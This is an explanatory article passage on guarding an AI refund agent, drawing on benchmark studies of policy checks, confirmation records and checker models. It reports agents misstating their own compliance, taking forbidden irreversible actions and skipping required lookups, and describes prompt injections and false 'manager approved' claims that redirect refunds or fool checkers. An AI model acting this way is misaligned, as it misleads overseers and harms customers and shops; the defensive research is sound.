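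Requests that describe a record without naming it are harder to check. If a customer asks for a refund on "my most expensive order", the request contains no order number to check the agent's choice against. For similar requests on AgentDojo, such as deleting the largest file, FORGE works out the answer from the list that the tool returned and compares it with the agent's choice. It also has to keep earlier versions of the list. After the agent deletes the largest file, the next one becomes the largest, and a check against only the updated list would allow the agent to delete that too.

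An attack can still succeed if it resembles the user's request closely enough. In three runs without the repeated request, the agent booked a hotel the attacker wanted. The user had asked for a hotel in the same city on the same dates, and the policy had no rule about price or rating. A shop would have the same gap if it checked the order number on a refund but not the amount.

### Security from an agent that can't write

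LeanGuard's results on DTap look impressive until one sees what the agent was allowed to do. Sankar and colleagues gave it permission to read public data and the customer's own records, but no permission to change anything. Each cell shows the rate without LeanGuard and then with it:

| Kind of work | Ordinary tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
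| All seven kinds tested | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |

Telecom tasks kept their full success rate because they rarely involved changing a record. In other domains, LeanGuard blocked legitimate changes along with malicious ones. About half of the lost tasks were medical tasks where the agent could not register the patient, and most of the others needed a booking, trade or similar change that nobody had authorized. In the attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard had allowed no changes to records, so the harm came from what the agent told the user.

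Without LeanGuard, a somewhat more capable model also may not be safer. Direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest Qwen model, 74.4% against the model with 9 billion parameters, and 40.3% against the largest model. The smallest model completed only a fifth of its ordinary tasks, so it probably failed at many of the harmful ones too.

A read-only agent is a reasonable choice for a shop that wants to answer questions about orders. But the 5.9% is weak evidence about an agent that can pay refunds, because Sankar and colleagues did not test LeanGuard on these attacks with write permissions. The closest evidence comes from FORGE's check on each input. On AgentDojo, the check reduced the number of completed tasks by about a quarter without an attack and by about an eighth under attack.

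The refund agent could do better than that, because its job is narrower than the office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo. The shop can grant it one write action, a refund on an order that belongs to the signed-in customer, and have code take the amount and destination from the payment record. If an injection in an order note causes the agent to try to send the $180 elsewhere, the attempt fails because the refund call has no destination field. At worst, the agent could use this tool to propose a refund the customer didn't ask for, which the shop would refuse without the customer's confirmation.

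## Customer consent and promises made in conversation

A policy check can refuse any refund that the customer has not confirmed, but the shop's software first has to establish whether they confirmed it. Unlike the delivery date, which is stored in the order system, the customer's agreement comes from the conversation. The shop also has to explain the terms before the customer agrees and must not promise anything its policy forbids.

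The retail policy in τ²-bench lets an agent change the items in an order only once, so it requires the agent to remind customers to list everything they want changed. A customer who says yes without hearing this reminder may lose the chance to change a second item.

### What a confirmation record holds

Suppose the customer with account 4471 has discussed both kinds of refund for order 8816 and agreed to a $180 refund to the bank card. In the LeanGuard design that Sankar and colleagues describe, the software first builds a proposal from the pending tool call. The proposal contains the action, its inputs, the order it affects, the current version of the relevant records and the details shown to the customer. The customer's approval creates a confirmation record for that proposal only.

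If the agent then tries to issue a gift card, the software compares the record with the new call:

| | What the customer approved | What the agent proposes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund | Refund | Yes |
| Account and order | 4471, order 8816 | 4471, order 8816 | Yes |
| Amount | $180 | $180 | Yes |
| Destination | Original bank card | Gift card | **No** |
| Version of the records | 52 | 52 | Yes |

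The customer agreed to a different refund, so the software blocks the call. The shop has to ask the customer again about the gift card refund, and staff still have to approve it.

If a colleague refunds $60 for a missing part before the payment goes out, the version changes and the old approval no longer matches it. The version should change only when facts that matter to the refund change. Otherwise, a harmless note about the delivery would force the customer to confirm again.

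The record can be used only once, and in LeanGuard's policy for DTap, approval of a sensitive action also expires after ten minutes. Ten minutes is enough for a card refund that the shop pays immediately, but staff may take hours to decide on a gift card. The shop could keep the customer's approval valid until staff decide, provided nothing else has changed and the customer hasn't withdrawn it.

### A button or a sentence

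The shop can collect the approval with a button, such as "Refund $180 to my bank card". The software should write the label from the stored call, because a label written by the model could describe a card refund when the call specifies a gift card.

The alternative is to have a model interpret the customer's reply. "Yes, if it arrives by Friday" is conditional. "Sure, but couldn't I have a gift card?" starts as agreement to one form of refund and ends as a request for another. If the agent has just asked two questions, a bare "yes" might answer either. A good model will interpret most such replies correctly, but the shop would pay some refunds because the model misread the reply.

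LeanGuard's mathematical proofs show that the software requires a matching, unused record, but not that the record reflects what the customer meant. In the τ²-bench experiments, Sankar and colleagues used a separate model call in place of the confirmation screen, and it made mistakes, such as leaving the customer's price limit out of one approval.

Buttons have weaknesses too, since people tap them without reading and a caller may have no screen. For calls, the shop would need to play a fixed statement of the terms and ask the caller to press 1, or send a link to its app. The division of work is fairly clear in a chat, where the model can work out what the customer wants and propose it, but only the button creates the record of consent.

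A person or a model has to read the conversation to check whether the agent explained an option properly or offered the travel insurance that an airline's policy requires it to mention, because a button can't show either.

### PolicyGuard: a check before each write action

*PolicyGuard*, released in June 2026 by researchers at the Korean university KAIST and the company DeepAuto.ai, describes a check by a second model for this purpose. It divides τ²-bench's airline policy into 43 requirements and classes 29 of them as procedural, meaning that the inputs to a tool call don't contain enough information to check whether the requirement has been met.

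Only 19 of the 29 rules in the researchers' list depend on something the customer or agent said, so less than two thirds of the policy needs a model to read the conversation. The other 10 need only an earlier lookup, such as whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. An ordinary policy check with access to the booking records could handle those.

The researchers also prove a limit on checks that receive only the tool call. Let p be the probability that a call follows the policy, given both the call and everything that came before it. If a check estimates that probability from the call alone, its average squared error is at least

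E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)]

Here E is an average and Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The first part is the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by ignoring it. Suppose an agent makes identical $180 refund calls, half after the customer clearly says yes and half without asking the customer. With the history, p is always 1 or 0, so the first part is zero. Without it, the best estimate for every call is 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25 and makes the check no better than chance. A confirmation record also removes this error, because it supplies the missing fact without a model having to find it in the conversation.

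PolicyGuard checks the write actions an agent proposes, but not its lookups. A second model receives the proposed call, the written policy, the conversation with its tool results, and a checklist for that tool, which a model generated from the policy beforehand. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then allows or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it returns feedback to the agent on what is missing, such as the customer's answer about insurance.

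GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attempted the 50 airline tasks four times, with the same model as agent and checker. The agent should refuse in 24 of the tasks and make a change in the other 26. With PolicyGuard, all three agents correctly refused in every attempt at the 24 refusal tasks. On the other 26, the share of tasks handled correctly in all four attempts (pass^4) stayed at 19% for GPT and 23% for Gemini, and rose from 50% to 58% for Claude. The whole net gain for GPT and Gemini therefore came from better refusals. A shop whose customers mostly ask for things they are entitled to would probably gain less.

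In one variant, the checker received the policy and the agent's tool calls and results, but not the conversation between the customer and agent, so it had no evidence that the customer had agreed to anything. The agent completed none of its 104 runs on tasks that required a change, compared with 26% when the same checker received the conversation.

A separate check also worked better than asking the agent to review its own work. When both used the same model, policy and checklist, self-review raised GPT's pass^4 from 46% to 50%, and the separate check raised it to 58%.

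PolicyGuard added about 0.7 to 1.6 cents to the cost of a conversation. The delay is more noticeable, since the average conversation took 13 seconds longer with GPT, 19 with Claude and 45 with Gemini. Using a smaller model to check GPT removed nearly all of the delay, but pass^4 fell from 58% to 52%.

### PolicyGuide: guidance before each reply

An agent may already have skipped a step by the time it proposes a write action. In telecom support, it may never propose one, because customers make the changes on their own phones. *PolicyGuide*, an August paper by the same researchers, addresses both problems with a second model that tracks each request on a map of the workflow.

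The second model runs before the agent answers each customer message. It receives the policy, the list of tools, the map, the conversation and a saved record of where each request stands. It finds the first step the agent hasn't completed and sends it to the agent as the next instruction. It also runs after the software intercepts a write action that the current step doesn't authorize.

The researchers again ran each task four times, with the same model as agent and checker. These are the pass^4 results:

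| Tasks and agent | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Airline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| Retail, GPT 5.4 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom, GPT 5.4 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

Telecom accounts for most of PolicyGuide's advantage. The researchers count 27 of 50 telecom requirements as steps that must wait for the result of an earlier step, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for the retailer. The retail differences are small enough to be chance, so a shop that mainly handles returns may see little benefit.

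An agent can also reach the right result without following the required procedure. In 160 telecom runs with PolicyGuide, the agent reached the right result 142 times, but it completed every required step in order, including getting the customer's consent, in only 90 of those. Without a checker, the figures were 79 and 28.

PolicyGuide is much more expensive than PolicyGuard. The second model cost 34 to 56 cents per conversation, and the average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35. It ran seven or eight times per retail conversation, so the customer would wait roughly 20 seconds longer for each reply.

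PolicyGuide also can't reliably stop an agent that retries a blocked action. After intercepting one unauthorized write action, it lets later ones through until the customer sends another message. When the researchers forced an agent to repeat a blocked action immediately in 13 test situations, the action went through every time. A shop that used PolicyGuide would still need an ordinary policy check and a confirmation record to stop the $180 gift card.

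### When the checker is wrong

A second model that checks an agent's actions can approve a bad one because it relies on the agent's claims. In one PolicyGuard run, the checker accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover the extra fare for a flight change, but the card's balance was too low. In another, it accepted the agent's claim that a particular flight existed on the date the customer wanted. The booking system rejected both calls, so no harm resulted, but a refund system might not have caught a similar mistake.

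Such errors matter more when the agent and checker share them. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong refund in 2% of cases and the checker misses a tenth of those. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2% of cases end in a wrong refund. But if the same persuasive message fools both, the checker offers little protection against it. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, PolicyGuard's pass^4 on the refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%, still above the 75% without a checker.

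The checker can also block valid requests. One customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", but Gemini blocked the change because the reply wasn't literally "yes". The agent completed that task in all four runs without PolicyGuard, but in only one of four with it. In another task, the checker required the agent to make a formal insurance offer to a customer who had already declined insurance.

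Some of these errors come from the checklist. The researchers compared their airline checklist with the policy and found that it omitted one requirement and only partly covered eight others. It also listed three free bags instead of four for some passengers. The checker also receives the original policy, which reduces the effect of these mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it will follow the correct version.

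Sankar and colleagues found similar problems when they audited the language model that had looked for policy violations in their τ²-bench conversations. With LeanGuard active and giving reasons for its refusals, this judge flagged 88 conversations. They contained 97 flagged calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed:

| The judge's objection | Calls |
|---|---|
| The customer hadn't agreed, although LeanGuard had a confirmation record | 38 |
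| The action broke a rule that LeanGuard had checked using facts the judge didn't have | 22 |
| The agent handled the customer's requests in the wrong order | 14 |
| The agent shouldn't have transferred the customer to staff | 11 |
| The customer hadn't agreed to an action for which LeanGuard requires no confirmation | 7 |
| Other objections | 5 |

Some of these objections were wrong. The judge objected to 18 activations of data roaming, for instance, although the simulator had reported that the customers' phones were abroad. The 14 objections about the order of requests concerned something the written policy doesn't regulate. But the judge also found real problems that no LeanGuard rule covered, such as agents giving up too early and transferring the customer.

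The 38 disputes about consent are harder to settle. One model read the conversation and recorded the confirmations, while another read it and raised the objections. The audit found that some of the confirmation records were wrong. The judge was also one of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own conversations. If customers gave consent by tapping a real button, the shop could look up what they had tapped.

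### Harm without a tool call

An agent can harm a customer without calling any tool, for example by inventing a return policy or asking for a card number it doesn't need. Checks on tool calls can't block these messages.

In Sankar and colleagues' tests, some attacks count as successful based on the agent's reply alone. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of conversations with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. LeanGuard doesn't inspect replies, so the difference may come from lookups it blocked or from which conversations the test could score. The customer service attacks that still worked mostly made the agent misstate company policy or abuse the customer. In travel, they made it ask for unnecessary personal information or payment details.

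PolicyGuard also doesn't stop an agent from promising a refund without calling the refund tool. PolicyGuide advises the agent before it writes a reply, but doesn't check the reply before the customer receives it. A shop could have a second model read every outgoing message, but this would cause more delay and more false alarms.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

A false reply can also cost the company money. On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

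Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare within the 90 days, but didn't get it. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides couldn't agree on a refund. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, that relying on the statement was reasonable, and that doing so caused a loss.

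Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what it told customers. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, because customers have no reason to trust one part of a website more than another.

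Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the two fares listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 but Rivers used C$1,630.36.

The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, points out. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without submitting them, so a company with clear terms might do better. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care but didn't explain what reasonable care would involve, so a shop can't learn from the decision how much testing is enough.

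The airline also didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and in 2022 the chatbot may well have been scripted. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the technology, so it should apply at least as well to a language model.

Lawyers still start from this case. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) uses it to introduce the question of chatbot liability for South African companies. A later German ruling is similar, although it concerns search results, not customer service. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that on June 9 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users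 know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

Business Law Today advises companies to warn customers about an AI tool's limitations. That may be worth doing, but neither ruling suggests that a general warning would be enough. Air Canada had linked to the correct policy in the same answer that misstated it.

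### If the agent promises the gift card

Suppose the agent writes, "I've put $180 on a gift card for you", and the policy check then blocks the call. Under Rivers's approach, the customer would have to show a loss from relying on that message. If the shop corrects it within a minute, the customer probably hasn't lost anything. But if the agent had said before the purchase that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, and the customer bought the item for that reason, the claim would look much like Moffatt's. Contract and consumer law may give the customer other claims.

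The shop can prevent many such messages. It can have its software, rather than the model, confirm refunds to customers, and only after the payment system reports that the refund succeeded. When a customer asks about returns, the agent can insert the shop's approved wording, with the deadline taken from the order record.

If a wrong promise still reaches a customer, a staff member should read the conversation to see how the customer obtained it, then decide whether to honor it. Honoring a $180 promise may well cost less than arguing about it, but a shop that honors every promise gives thieves a reason to talk the agent into generous ones.

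## Testing before launch and auditing afterwards

Even if each control works by itself, the shop can still pay a wrong refund when two controls are incompatible. For example, the policy check might require the delivery date while the order system sends the purchase date. Before launch, the shop should test the complete agent with simulated customers and a copy of its systems, where a wrong refund costs nothing.

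### Six kinds of test

| Kind of test | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | The customer returns $180 headphones on day 20 and wants the money back on the bank card | One refund of $180, after the customer confirms it |
| Request the agent must refuse | The same request on day 31 | No refund, and an accurate explanation |
| Missing or conflicting records | The delivery company and the order system give different delivery dates | The case goes to staff |
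| Failed system | The payment system pays, but its reply gets lost | One refund, however often the software retries |
| Repeated attempts | The customer asks for three $90 refunds in three chats | The $200 customer cap stops the third |
| Hostile customer | The customer claims that a manager has approved a gift card | No gift card without a staff approval on record |

Tests for failed systems should also cover failures in the controls. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents with hostile customers, a check by a second model hit errors on 22 calls with one model, and the software let them through. A shop could easily miss this fault because the check works the rest of the time.

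Simulated customers don't always get far enough in a conversation to test a refund. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to play customers and look for policy violations by an AI travel agent. The agent often searched for flights but rarely reached a booking, change or cancellation, so the simulated customers could not expose violations of the rules on those actions. A shop can start some tests later in the conversation, with the customer signed in and the order already found, and count how many tests reach a refund call.

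In PROBE, the test customers who exposed more errors left out a detail the agent needed or combined ordinary requests so that several policies applied at once. In one conversation, the agent asked for the missing departure city but also sent a flight search without it, a mistake that was visible only in the record of tool calls.

The shop can find gaps in its tests by breaking the agent on purpose. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) does this to an airline agent in seven ways. One version lacks the policy's 24-hour cancellation clause, another has "cannot" changed to "can" in a rule, and a third always transfers the customer to a person. If the shop deletes its 30-day rule from a test copy of the agent and every test still passes, no test covers that rule.

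Developers should also keep some tests hidden from themselves. In December 2025 the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples included some from the test. A shop makes the same mistake if it pastes failed test conversations into the prompt and then runs those tests again.

### Four separate scores

An agent that sends every customer to staff never pays a forbidden refund, and one that pays everybody completes every legitimate return. A single score can make either look good, so the shop needs at least four:

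| Score | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Requests the agent handled fully and correctly | Requests it should handle |
| Forbidden actions | Conversations in which an action broke policy and took effect | All conversations, with a separate figure for requests it must refuse |
| Wrongly blocked actions | Permitted calls that a check stopped | All permitted calls the agent proposed |
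| Hand-offs | Needed and needless transfers to staff, counted separately | All conversations |

TACT-Bench, which compares two checks called Tool-Guard and Policy-Guard, shows why wrongly blocked actions need their own score. In conversations with hostile customers, Policy-Guard blocked 20.7% to 57.5% of proposed write actions, depending on the agent's model, while Tool-Guard blocked 5.0% to 25.0%. With ordinary customers, Policy-Guard still blocked 18.4% to 38.3%, while Tool-Guard blocked at most 5.9%. Some of those blocks were probably correct, since agents make mistakes with honest customers too. But most of Policy-Guard's extra blocking with ordinary customers looks unnecessary, because Tool-Guard prevented every policy breach in those conversations and Policy-Guard did not.

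The shop can estimate before launch how often its rules will wrongly block actions by replaying old conversations that ended well, the method that caught NOMOS's reversed billing rule. It should choose the threshold for flagging a rule carefully. Yu and colleagues had NOMOS flag a rule only if it refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool in successful runs, so NOMOS did not flag an airline confirmation rule that refused 5 of 6 bookings (83%). With so few calls, someone should read all five refusals. Replaying also can't test a rule if no successful run used its tool.

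A script can compare the final records with the right answer, but a person or model has to judge the conversation. *Generated Evaluation Suites* used both a script and a model to assess 488 airline conversations, and they agreed on only 75% of verdicts. Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The model was stricter than the script in 16% of conversations and more lenient in 10%. It was especially strict with the agent that transferred everyone, failing 26% of the conversations that the script had passed. A needless transfer can leave every record correct, so transfers need a separate score.

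### Where the failures concentrate

The average success rate also says little about which requests the agent can handle. Without FORGE, the airline agents that Palumbo and colleagues tested succeeded in 74.7% of attempts. If every attempt at every task had that same chance, an agent would succeed four times in a row on 0.747⁴, or 31%, of tasks. The agents actually did so on 58.0%:

| Model | pass^1 | pass^4 if all tasks were equally hard | Actual pass^4 |
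|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 38% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 16% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 46% | 76.0% |
| All three | 74.7% | 31% | 58.0% |

Some tasks were harder than others. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half its tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest. Its average success rate is 75%, and 0.75⁴ is 32%. But its pass^4 is (1 + 0.5⁴) / 2, or 53%, because it never fails the easy tasks. Over eight attempts the gap widens, with pass^8 at 50% and 0.75⁸ at 10%.

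The airline results follow a similar pattern. Three models each attempted 50 tasks four times. In 87 of the 150 model-task pairs, the model succeeded every time. In the other 63 pairs, the models failed 152 of 252 attempts, a success rate of only 40%.

The case for launching is therefore stronger than it seems from the 31% alone. If the agent reliably refunds returns to the original card but often fails at exchanges with a price difference, the shop can launch it for returns and send exchanges to staff. The software must detect exchanges early enough to route them. If failures depend on something that happens later, such as a customer changing their mind, the shop needs a rule for transferring the customer to staff mid-conversation.

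Four successes are still weak evidence about any one task. An agent that fails one attempt in ten usually passes four in a row, so some of the 87 pairs would probably fail on a fifth or sixth attempt. The shop should also check the expected answer for any test that always fails, because the test may be wrong. τ²-bench's airline tasks needed corrections for this reason.

### Current benchmark scores

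Public benchmarks no longer separate the best agents on some kinds of work. Palumbo and colleagues left out τ²-bench's telecom tasks because the best pass rate on the leaderboard was already above 98%. But that rate is for one model in one setup, and in *PolicyGuide*'s tests, GPT 5.4 without a checker passed only 19.3% of telecom tasks in all four attempts.

The newer banking tasks in τ³-bench are much harder. According to Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the agent has to search 698 documents, including internal procedures for disputes and identity checks. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. Qwen3.8 Max leads Artificial Analysis' undated *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* ranking with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is in the top three, but the ranking may predate their newest models.

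A shop that offers both chat and phone support should test each one, because a good result in chat doesn't carry over to the phone. *τ-Voice* tested voice agents on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks and found that, with background noise and varied accents, they kept only 30% to 45% of the ability of text agents. But Barres, one of τ²-bench's creators, wrote in May 2026 that in about eight months voice agents had closed most of the gap to text models that answer without step-by-step reasoning.

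### Correct records, skipped checks

An airline allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says, "I booked this flight this morning, please cancel it," and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If the customer told the truth, the final records are correct and the benchmark counts a success, even though the agent would have done the same for a customer who lied.

In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) call this a near miss. Their software finds them by replaying the guard code that IBM's earlier system generates from a written policy. Whenever the guard code needs a fact, the software searches the conversation for an earlier lookup that returned it. If no tool had returned the fact before the agent acted, the action was a near miss.

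One study ran six models on 50 airline tasks, four times each. In a near miss, the agent skipped a required lookup but the run still ended in the correct state. Near misses made up between 8% and 17% of the runs with a write action. The share among successful runs must be higher, because the total includes failed runs. GPT-5 chat had the lowest rate of visible policy violations, 12% of all runs, but the highest rate of near misses. The most common near miss was changing a flight without checking that the new one was available. Some agents also assumed that the payment method on the original booking was still valid.

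The PolicyGuide study later counted individual write actions instead of runs. In successful airline runs, 25.4% of write actions lacked a required lookup when the agent had no checker, compared with 32.5% with PolicyGuard and 15.6% with PolicyGuide. In successful retail runs, the figures were 47.6%, 47.3% and 34.7%. So PolicyGuard's better task scores did not come from more careful lookups.

A shop can expose near misses by running an ordinary test twice. The customer says the same thing both times, but in the second run the order record shows delivery 31 days ago, one day past the 30-day refund window. An agent that takes the customer's word will approve both refunds. A policy check that independently looks up the delivery date will stop the second, but it can enforce only the rules somebody has written into it.

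A conversation can look successful even when the agent has left incorrect records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that 78% of the failures it observed on τ²-bench's airline tasks were silent in this way. An auditor who reads only the messages would miss them.

An extra step can itself break a rule. In an example from *AgentTrustCI* (2026), a tool for testing agents before release, an agent may fetch one product's details directly but may not search the catalog. If it searches first, it breaks that rule even though the customer gets the right answer. The owner of the process should decide whether that matters. Searching a product catalog is probably harmless, but searching other customers' orders would not be.

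### Violations in most runs

In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) relabeled airline and retail runs from τ³-bench. Their checks included consent and what agents told customers, which *Near-Miss* did not cover. They found at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B, both small models.

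Three stronger models labeled every run, and the majority label was used. Two people then labeled 30 random runs, resolved their disagreements, and agreed with the models on 27. That is good agreement, but an error rate around 10% could still change the totals noticeably. The counts include runs the benchmark had already failed, so they do not mean that 75% or 93% of apparent successes involved a violation.

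They are also far higher than the 9.7% that a model judge found in the LeanGuard experiments. Those experiments used different agents, and Sankar and colleagues had the judge count only tool calls that broke the policy. Hua and colleagues also counted statements to the customer with no basis in the records, and requests the agent should not have handled. A shop that reports a violation rate should therefore say which rules it counted, since the rate can fall simply because the auditors stopped checking replies.

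### Errors in the labels

People who label violations make mistakes too, even when they use a script. For *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) labeled 300 older airline and retail conversations and then audited their own work. Their script matched each tool call to its result by ID number, but most conversations reused those numbers, so it paired some completed actions with unrelated results. After they fixed this, the violation counts for five simple rules rose by one to seven each, and the count for a rule about charges or refunds above $100 rose from 64 to 79.

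The original script for the $100 rule also wrongly added up catalog prices instead of the amounts customers paid or received. Another script counted orders that merely appeared in a customer's profile as orders the agent had changed.

Nagarajan and colleagues could not fix two of the rules and dropped them as ambiguous. One prohibited changes to a reservation the user had not named, but the script accepted only the six-character booking code as a name, and customers usually describe the trip instead. The other treated a flight from JFK as unrequested when the customer had asked to leave from New York. A second script, written independently from the same policy text, had helped them find the errors. A shop could use the same method for its most important rules.

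Rabinovich and colleagues had a similar problem with software that searches for skipped lookups. On about 400 runs that one of them had labeled by hand, code written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every near miss and raised no false alarms. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found them all, but more than half its alarms were false, so it would have put the near-miss rate at 17% to 20% when the true rate was 7%.

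### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the shop tests the agent 300 times and a careful audit finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of n clean runs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a violation, the shop can be 95% confident that the agent's violation rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the auditors find one violation, the shop needs 473 runs in total to support the 1% limit. It should choose the number of runs in advance, because extending a test until it passes makes the result less reliable.

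The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Repeating 50 tasks six times also makes 300 runs, but failures concentrate on particular tasks. In the worst case, every repetition of a task gives the same result, so the 300 runs provide only as much information as 50, and the limit is 5.8%.

It also assumes that the audit catches every violation. Hua and colleagues' software at first detected violations in only 18% of the τ³-bench runs that contained them. At that detection rate, 300 clean results would be consistent with a true violation rate as high as about 5.5%. After they changed the agents' software to record customers' approvals as separate entries, the detection rate rose to 60%, which lowers the limit to 1.7%.

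Tests with polite customers, however many there are, can't show how much a thief could achieve, because a thief looks for the one message that works. A 1% limit on violations may also be too loose for some actions. At 1,500 refunds a month, it allows 15 violations, which may be tolerable if the agent forgot to mention a deadline but not if it paid strangers.

### What the audit log records

After launch, the shop needs a record from which somebody can reconstruct any refund. For the $180 refund, it might contain:

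| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | Account 4471, signed in at 2:02 p.m. |
| Agent | The refund agent, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Credential | The access token's number, but not the token itself |
| Proposed action | Refund $180 on order 8816 to the original bank card |
| Consent | The number of the customer's confirmation record |
| Rule version | The returns policy in force when the customer ordered |
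| Facts used | $180 paid, delivered 20 days ago, nothing refunded yet, with the source and time of each fact |
| Decision | Allowed by the policy check, no staff approval required |
| Outcome | Paid, with the payment system's reference number |

The log should include lookups, since auditors can't find near misses without them, and blocked tool calls, since a thief may make several attempts before one works. It must also record who performed each action. When Nagarajan and colleagues had a model summarize telecom conversations, the summaries often left this out. In 14 conversations, customers had changed the roaming setting on their own phones, but the summary didn't identify who had done it. A second model wrongly attributed the change to the agent in 12 of them.

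The agent should not write its own audit log. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of how well agents follow long company handbooks, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had complied, often citing the sections it had broken. In one task, the agent should have paused an employee's departure process and asked a person. In every trial the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 revoked the employee's access, requested final pay and announced the departure to colleagues, although it had already retrieved the facts that should have stopped it.

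Hua and colleagues instead log each call from within the shared code that runs the agent's tools. Logging took less than 20 milliseconds per call. To reveal tampering, the software computes a short fingerprint from each entry and the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. This does not help if the company deletes an entry before publishing any fingerprint. In one trial, the verifier missed such a deletion until the customer could present a signed copy of the fingerprint. A shop could offer a simpler safeguard by emailing the customer a receipt for every refund or account change.

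Companies often want to check old conversations against a new rule. Nagarajan and colleagues had a model write one detailed summary of each conversation, which another model could check against later rules. For seven rules on airline and retail conversations, this used about half as many tokens (the units of text by which suppliers charge) as rereading every conversation for each rule. But for rules that required adding up amounts or counting orders, a larger model that reread the full conversation was more accurate. Companies should also keep the original conversations, because checks that rely on a summary will miss any fact it omits. The conversations and summaries both contain personal data and need the same access limits as the customer records.

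### Sampling and alerts

Software can compare every write action with the log and the rules, but staff have time to read only some conversations. Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of how often the agent misleads customers, but it is a slow way to find rare problems. If 1% of conversations contain a false promise, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one. The shop should therefore also read conversations with warning signs, such as a new email address, a gift card request or several blocked calls, and leave these extra conversations out of the estimate.

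*Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes a tool that could help with both groups. It extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks recorded runs against them. It can only check rules that are in the prompt, so it may miss the same omissions as the agent.

Some events should never happen, so a single one should trigger an alert. Examples are an agent refund that appears in the payment system but not in the log, and refunds that total more than the original payment. Other alerts depend on what is normal. If the agent averages four blocked gift card requests a day, twelve or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in three years. Such a jump could mean an attack or a faulty rule, so someone should look at it the same day.

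Partnership on AI warns that live monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that badly tuned alerts may overwhelm the people who receive them. Counting blocked calls and comparing totals costs very little. Having a second model read every conversation is expensive, so a shop might reserve that review for conversations that involve a write action.

### Releasing the agent in stages

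The first problems after launch may come mainly from the agent's connections to other systems rather than from the model's judgment. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that new agents usually enter service only partly integrated with other systems, and that the resulting defects can hide the errors that monitoring is meant to catch. For example, if the order lookup fails half the time, the shop learns little about how well the agent applies the return window.

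A release in stages lets the shop fix such defects while little money is at risk:

| Stage | What the agent may do | When to move on |
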